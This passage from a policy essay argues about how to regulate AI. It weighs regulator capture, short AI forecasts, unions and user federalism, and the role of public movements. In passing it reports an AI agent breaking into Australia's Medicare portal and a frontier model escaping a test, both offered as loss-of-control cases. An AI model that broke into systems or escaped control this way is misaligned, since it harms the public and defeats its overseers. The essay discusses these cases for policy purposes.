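A government that also licensed AI models could have threatened to cut Anthropic off from every American customer, and since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a licensing official who refused to take part might have little protection from being fired. On this view, anyone who fears concentrated power should fear a strong AI regulator at least as much as a strong AI company.

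The best reply is that the government did all this without an AI regulator, using purchasing and military powers it would still have if Congress never created one.

Leaving companies large and unregulated also leaves them open to government pressure. When so many people depend on one service, a government can influence what they see by pressuring its owner. Techdirt points out that a protester in Cairo held up a sign praising Facebook in January 2011, and that fourteen years later Mark Zuckerberg sat ahead of the incoming cabinet at Trump's inauguration. *Platform Federalism* (Monteiro, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who says private companies are tempting targets for governments to co-opt, and that larger and more influential ones are more tempting.

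This reply shows that weak regulators offer no protection, but a strong one might still be unsafe. A licensing office would give the government one more way to threaten a company. Congress could reduce the risk by dividing the powers. One body might inspect models, while an order to block a release would expire after a few weeks unless a judge renewed it. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort have argued that splitting regulators makes collusion with industry harder. Moss and Carpenter, drawing on McCarty's work, warn that it can also spread expertise too thinly, a serious problem when a few dozen specialists do most of the work.

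Laws and movements may still need regulatory capacity behind them, but given this objection, the case for putting all of it in one licensing office under the president is weak.

### There may be no time

In her Niskanen Center essay, Jennifer Burns dates the reform of industrial capitalism from the completion of the transcontinental railroad in 1869 to the New Deal laws of the late 1930s. She calls this period roughly sixty years, though it is closer to seventy. Some AI forecasters expect a greater change within two years.

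The AI Futures Project predicts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a great deal. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at almost every task before 2028. Sentinel, another forecasting group, has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

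The record of recent AI predictions is a reason not to dismiss such dates as hype. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that even AI experts had underestimated AI progress. Only company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

The railroad commissioners waited 19 years for the power to set rates. An AI regulator that took as long would not be effective until about 2045. People who accept forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon may therefore prefer something quicker, such as an agreement between AI labs or a halt to new data centres.

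Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think there is more time than that. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They want institutions to reform and consider society's ability to withstand shocks the most neglected defence.

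This argument is persuasive for harms that depend on adoption. A hospital or a bank may need years to reorganise its work around AI, which gives governments some time to prepare for job losses. The argument is less persuasive for loss of control. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal could do so without the Australian government adopting it. AI laboratories can also automate their own research faster than most employers can automate their work, because they build the tools.

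Even if the forecasts of short timelines are right, the quicker alternatives need some regulatory capacity too. A laboratory that pauses has to know that its rivals have also stopped, so someone must check their computers and records. A halt to building new data centres is easier to check, but it leaves companies free to use the ones they have.

Governments can also move faster than they did with the railroads. Congress could have avoided much of the 19-year delay by granting the missing power at the start. It gave the FDA a veto over new drugs within a year of the sulfanilamide deaths of 1937. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after it gained the power to impose fines, although that was two years after the AI Act became law. Burns herself suggests that reform may come faster this time because economic upheavals are also coming faster.

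Laws and movements could need regulatory capacity even if it will not arrive in time, so the lack of time does not refute the claim that they do. But when time is short, a small team of evaluators and the power to stop a dangerous model in an emergency would be more urgent than a complete licensing system.

### Unions and users could do the checking

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *American Capitalism* (1952) that private power tends to produce an opposing private power. When a few large companies dominate one side of a market, the people on the other side have a strong reason to organise. Steelworkers formed unions to bargain with the steel companies. Retail chains grew large enough to make manufacturers cut their prices. Sears, for example, bought tyres from Goodyear for 29 to 40 percent less than the going rate. Galbraith called this countervailing power and thought it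 often protected people better than competition did.

Stigler objected in 1954 that two powerful parties might just as easily share the gains between them. A union and an employer could agree on high wages and pass the cost on to customers.

Unions have already limited how some employers use AI. In 2023, film and television writers in the Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days. Under the contract they won, studios may not force writers to use AI and must tell them if any material they are given was generated by it. Actors also went on strike and won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves. The writers and actors did not have to wait for Congress or an AI agency, and they understood their own work better than an inspector would.

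But only about 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union. The writers also had a legal right to organise and bargain, which the National Labor Relations Board enforces for most private employees. The board could not decide cases for most of 2025, because Trump had dismissed a member and left it without a quorum. That unions depend on the state in this way fits Galbraith's view that helping weaker groups to organise had become one of government's main jobs. One of his examples was the 1935 law that created the board.

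Monteiro wants social media users to organise as well. When Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, it expected people to control what they saw with filtering tools they chose themselves. The tools never caught on, and the platforms made the decisions instead. Under what Monteiro calls platform federalism, communities of users would have the main say over content rules, ranking algorithms and the design of what they see. A group of nurses and a group of football fans on the same service could then choose quite different rules.

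The platform would keep a fixed list of powers over matters that affect the whole service, and could act against communities that broke the agreement. Users and the company would settle this division of powers through collective bargaining. Congress could encourage companies to take part by making their protection from liability depend on it.

Monteiro has good reason not to give this job to a regulator, because the First Amendment largely prevents officials from deciding which lawful posts a platform should favour. Officials could instead hold a platform to its own published rules, but he expects companies to respond by making those rules vague, as they have done with privacy policies. The First Amendment doesn't restrict users who choose rules for themselves.

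Monteiro's plan would still need public bodies to decide whether a company had really handed over power and so deserved its legal protection. He also accepts that regulators have a role in tackling illegal material, such as fraud and images of child abuse.

Unions and communities of users are poorly placed to deal with a frontier model that escapes from a test. The people it harms may never have used or worked with it, and they have no contract that lets them demand the developer's records. The objection therefore narrows the case for putting regulatory capacity first. Unions can do much of the checking in organised workplaces, and users may be the best judges of lawful speech, but both still need the state to protect their right to bargain.

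### Movements come first

Stigler thought it was pointless to preach to railroad commissioners. He wrote that the only way to get a different commission was to change its political support. If he was right, someone has to build that support before a regulator can be of much use, so a country that wants regulatory capacity should start with a movement.

Burns's history supports this. The landmark laws of industrial reform followed decades of strikes, investigations and campaigns in which several kinds of union rose and collapsed. Repeated economic crises gave farmers and city workers a common cause, though they had long disagreed over tariffs. She notes that the tobacco lawsuits of the 1990s came after most people had accepted that smoking was harmful and begun to disapprove of it. She sees early signs of a similar change in attitudes in school phone bans, silent book clubs and a campus movement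 called Reconnect.

Public alarm can also overcome the imbalance that Stigler described. Moss and Carpenter cite the federal toxic waste cleanup programme, which Congress created in 1980 against the chemical industry's wishes. The national press had just reported on Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump.

David Dagan, introducing the Niskanen Center forum, explains that movements take so long because people need time to invent ways of organising that suit a new economy and to work out what they are for, not only what they are against. Early industrial workers put their hopes in President Andrew Jackson, whose movement proved better at conquering land than at managing an industrial economy. Voters angry about AI could make a similar mistake by backing a leader with no workable plan.

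Officials can also influence the public. Harvey Wiley's bureau and the Bureau of Corporations had few powers, but the evidence they gathered helped win the stronger laws of 1906. A testing body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could do the same for AI if it published more of its findings.

This objection refutes the claim that capacity must come first in time, but the conclusion still holds because a movement that wins a law needs someone to enforce it. Movements do not always ask for enforcement capacity. Voters in November preferred bans on data centres to reviews and hearings, and the Anti-Saloon League won Prohibition without asking for enough people to enforce it. Supporters of regulated alcohol sales did better in 1933 because their plan was ready before repeal took effect.
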